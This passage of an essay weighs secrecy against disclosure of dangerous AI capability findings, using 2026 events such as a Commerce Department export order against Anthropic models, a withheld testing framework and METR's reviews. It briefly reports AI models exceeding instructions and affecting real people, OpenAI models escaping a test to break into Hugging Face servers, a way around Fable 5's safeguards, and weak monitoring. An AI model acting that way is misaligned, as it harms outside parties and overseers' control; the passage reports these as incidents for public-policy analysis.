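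A business outside Project Glasswing learned of the danger on 7 April but could not scan its code with a model of that class until four and a half months later, and then only as a paying enterprise customer. The announcement gave it time to prepare with weaker tools. Under a purely confidential scheme, it would have had no warning and still no access to the model.

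## Whether secrecy removes public checks on governments

Silence about a dangerous capability finding also hides it from people who could question the government's response. A government that learns of a finding may restrict the model, use it for its own purposes or do nothing, and any of these can be a mistake.

Outside checks on a government depend on information. Legislators can question officials or cut a budget only if they know there is something to ask about. A court acts when someone sues, and nobody can sue over an order they have never heard of. Journalists need documents or people willing to talk. Scientists need the test results to tell whether the danger is as large as officials believe. If only a company's executives and a few officials know of the finding, nobody outside that group can judge how they responded to it.

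Announcing that a finding exists would be enough to start legislators, lawyers and journalists asking questions. Scientists need more detail, much of which would also be useful to a rival. The argument about public checks therefore supports announcing a finding more easily than it supports publishing the evidence.

### What Congress did not know about the bomb

Kokotajlo makes this argument about AGI in the AI Futures Project essay. He predicts that the leaders of a project close to AGI would tell the president, if only to protect themselves. A whistleblower could alarm a president who knew nothing of the project, but a president who was already involved would see the whistleblower as a traitor. The president would lack the expertise to judge whether the system was safe, and would hesitate to bring in many specialists because any of them might leak.

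Kokotajlo cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent, writing that its managers hid it from Congress partly for fear of losing their funding. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, dropped his questions about the project at the request of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. But in 1944 Stimson told a few congressional leaders, who got the money approved without telling other members what it was for. These leaders could have refused to fund the project, but they had no independent physicists to consult. When some of the project's own physicists worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, they had to settle the question among themselves, which they did correctly. Kokotajlo expects AI developers to face equally serious questions and to rely more on speculation and less on calculation in answering them.

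He thinks openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to such questions. Suppose each qualified reader of a company's safety argument has an independent 1% chance of noticing a serious mistake. Forty insiders would have a 33% chance of catching it, and 400 readers would have a 98% chance. But if the mistake lies in evidence that only the insiders see, the extra readers can't notice it and the chance stays at 33%.

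Kokotajlo therefore proposes that companies give at least 10,000 outside researchers heavily monitored access to models still used only internally. That could expose many more mistakes, but it would also give people trying to steal or copy the models many more accounts to target. Publishing a company's safety argument carries much less of that risk.

### Ninety minutes in June

Kokotajlo's scenario is a forecast, but in June 2026 the American government did act against an AI company on evidence it hadn't published. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.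 According to *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by the non-profit group Protect Democracy, worldwide access ended within ninety minutes. The order was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

Anthropic objected the same day in its public *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), writing that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had offered only spoken evidence of what Anthropic took to be a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, which involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all already known. It added that other companies' public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same.

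Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) relays more alarming press reports that an American company had warned senior officials about the bypass. According to these reports, researchers had found a way to unlock the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attacks. If the reports were right, the department had good reason to hurry. If Anthropic was right, the government had forced the recall of a widely used product over a minor problem. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because the government had not published its evidence and Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem.

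The company's warning was a confidential report. Ding's model, which favours such reports in some conditions, includes no government that might overreact to one.

The department's legal reasoning was easier to challenge. It relied on powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown called this use novel. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill that would let the department control such access. By the end of June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the order, which customers had learned about from Anthropic's public statement.

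An informal request gives a court less to review than a formal order does. Earlier in the year, the White House had asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos. In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A customer denied access because of either request would have had no order to contest, and might never have known about the request unless someone revealed it.

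### Why the department backed down

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan reports that, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick warned that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

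The letter and the sequence of a partial exemption followed by a full one both suggest that private negotiation brought the reversal. But Lutnick would have had reason to present the retreat as a bargain even if public pressure had forced it, and that pressure was considerable. Anthropic had objected publicly, a customer had sued, and Axios reported that access to Mythos was a major topic at that month's G7 summit. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power to shut off access as a "kill switch". Most likely, the talks settled the terms and publicity made a long shutdown harder for the government to sustain. The department's internal messages from those 18 days could show how much each mattered.

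The order also affected a product people were already using, so they would have noticed the shutdown even if Anthropic had said nothing. If the government had restricted an unreleased model after a confidential report, the public would have had no such clue.

### The unpublished testing rules

Ten days before the export order, President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models before release. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a model, and selected trusted partners would get early access. On 3 August, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished. The official would not describe it, and reportedly said that its being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

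Protect Democracy requested the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It asked for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of participants, but not for the classified tests or thresholds. On 1 September, it sued four agencies in federal court in Washington (case 1:26-cv-03064). The group argues in its complaint that Congress can't oversee programmes whose terms it hasn't seen, and that companies excluded from early access can't find out why. Rothrock (2026), *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, by Legion's founder, supports the group's request for faster disclosure.

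On 30 October the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list of what it withheld, which came to 30 records and 60 pages:

| Withheld records | Pages | Some of the government's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; privileged deliberations |
| A draft executive order, cited as the record of legal authority | 7 | Privileged deliberations |
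| 28 messages naming trusted partners for AI companies | 46 | National security; confidential business information |

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The exemption it invoked covers only properly classified information, so its argument is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August unless someone classified the framework later or the official was mistaken. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by early November.

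Worries about proliferation give the government a reason to hide the partners' names. A thief could use the names to identify organisations that had a powerful model, and the unauthorised users of Mythos Preview got in through a vendor. A description of who submits a model to whom, and when, seems less likely to help anyone build or steal one.

The federal testing centre has become less open too. In May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. On 13 August, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick to ask why CAISI had reportedly removed documents about its testing agreements and why it had reportedly been blocked from publishing assessments of models. Khanna was relying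 on press reports, and CAISI had still published a joint assessment of a Chinese model with AISI in July.

The UK AISI has shown that a government tester can publish awkward results. On 4 August it reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 test runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access during these tests but has since stopped doing so, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

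### When publicity provokes governments

Publicity can also lead a government to act too quickly. OpenAI's June launch of the comparable GPT-5.5-Cyber drew little reaction in Washington while Anthropic was fighting the export order. Anthropic's warnings since April may have made its models an easier target. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department a factual basis for fearing that foreign militaries would use the models, and Anthropic had supplied much of the public evidence for those abilities.

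The comparison with OpenAI has problems, though, because GPT-5.5-Cyber was for vetted customers, while anyone could use Fable 5. OpenAI's quieter launch also didn't protect it for long, because the government asked it to restrict GPT-5.6 that same week. Axios cited reports that personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration had contributed to the order. Those reports became more plausible in August, when a federal judge ruled that earlier actions against the company, including the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, were "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). If hostility was the cause, quieter announcements might not have helped, and it was more important for outsiders to examine the evidence.

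Publicity could also turn competition between companies into a race between states. On 30 June, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Other governments could take that as a reason to build such models themselves. The shutdown led European lawmakers to argue that the European Union needed its own secure supply of AI. However, they were reacting to Washington's control over access, and a secretly negotiated restriction on foreign customers could have caused the same resentment once those customers found out.

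### Checks behind closed doors

Governments already oversee some secret work without publishing it. Legislators can hear classified evidence in closed session and refuse to fund a programme, and inspectors can read an agency's files. Either could review a confidential report about an AI model without revealing to rivals that a dangerous capability is feasible. But legislators have to know enough to ask for a closed session, and secrecy rules may stop them from consulting the scientists best able to explain what they hear.

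Public evidence makes oversight easier. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, another independent group, published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' actions. Five weeks later, METR's president testified about the incident at an open Senate hearing, where senators could question him about evidence that was already public (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

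Confidential access can, however, uncover problems that no number of people reading public reports could find. In August Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), its latest assessment of the dangers from its models. METR reviewed the fuller internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

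METR's criticism became public only because Anthropic chose not to veto or redact the review. The review was also fairly light, since METR based it entirely on Anthropic's internal report.

METR had deeper access for a later investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". The agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR and Anthropic researchers were both very uncertain how to interpret much of this evidence, so other scientists' views would have been especially useful, but those scientists couldn't see it.

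In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. The review gave the public an important conclusion without all the evidence needed to check it.

Preparing material for an outside evaluator can also expose mistakes. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests, and reported three. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, it found a set it had missed, which led it to a fourth case, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

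People disagree about how much protection such access offers. Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, too few staff and close social ties to AI companies. METR's published criticism shows that it can tell the public things Anthropic left out, but it can't force the company to act on them. METR also examines companies, not the government, so its access to Anthropic can't reveal how officials chose trusted partners or why they issued the June order. Checking that would require access to the government's own records.

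Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can form their own views. Publication would also reveal which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies they assess. She also wants competitors to learn about each other's safety methods from what is published, because sharing detailed information privately is socially and legally difficult. The same openness could help rivals improve their capabilities, and Cotra accepts that companies will need to redact some intellectual property.

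### What the law makes public

Disclosure laws divide information between the public and regulators in a similar way. The main requirements for the largest developers are:

| Rule | For the public | For the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework; risk summaries when a new model comes out | Summaries of risks from internal use; serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days |
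| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework and release reports similar to California's | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Full framework and model reports; serious incidents |

In California, a dangerous capability finding about an unreleased model would normally reach the state's Office of Emergency Services first, in a confidential summary, and the public might learn nothing until release. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that developers can remove trade secrets from what they publish, and that the state must leave them out of its own public reports. SB 53 also allows redactions to protect cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but developers must describe and justify the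 redactions as far as those concerns permit. The EU code of practice, which companies can choose to sign, similarly lets them omit sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dating from 29 September 2026, relies on audits. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The audits could catch mistakes a company has missed, but they will let the public check the government's response only if their findings become public.

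A lawsuit could weaken the public half of this system. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argues that the law violates its free speech rights and forces it to reveal trade secrets. A lower court refused to suspend the law, and the case is now before a federal appeals court. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that supporters of the law expect California to win. But a broad ruling for SpaceXAI on free speech could also endanger SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A ruling based only on trade secrets would threaten them less. Sokhansanj points out that laws can reduce that risk by sending sensitive information to regulators instead of the public.
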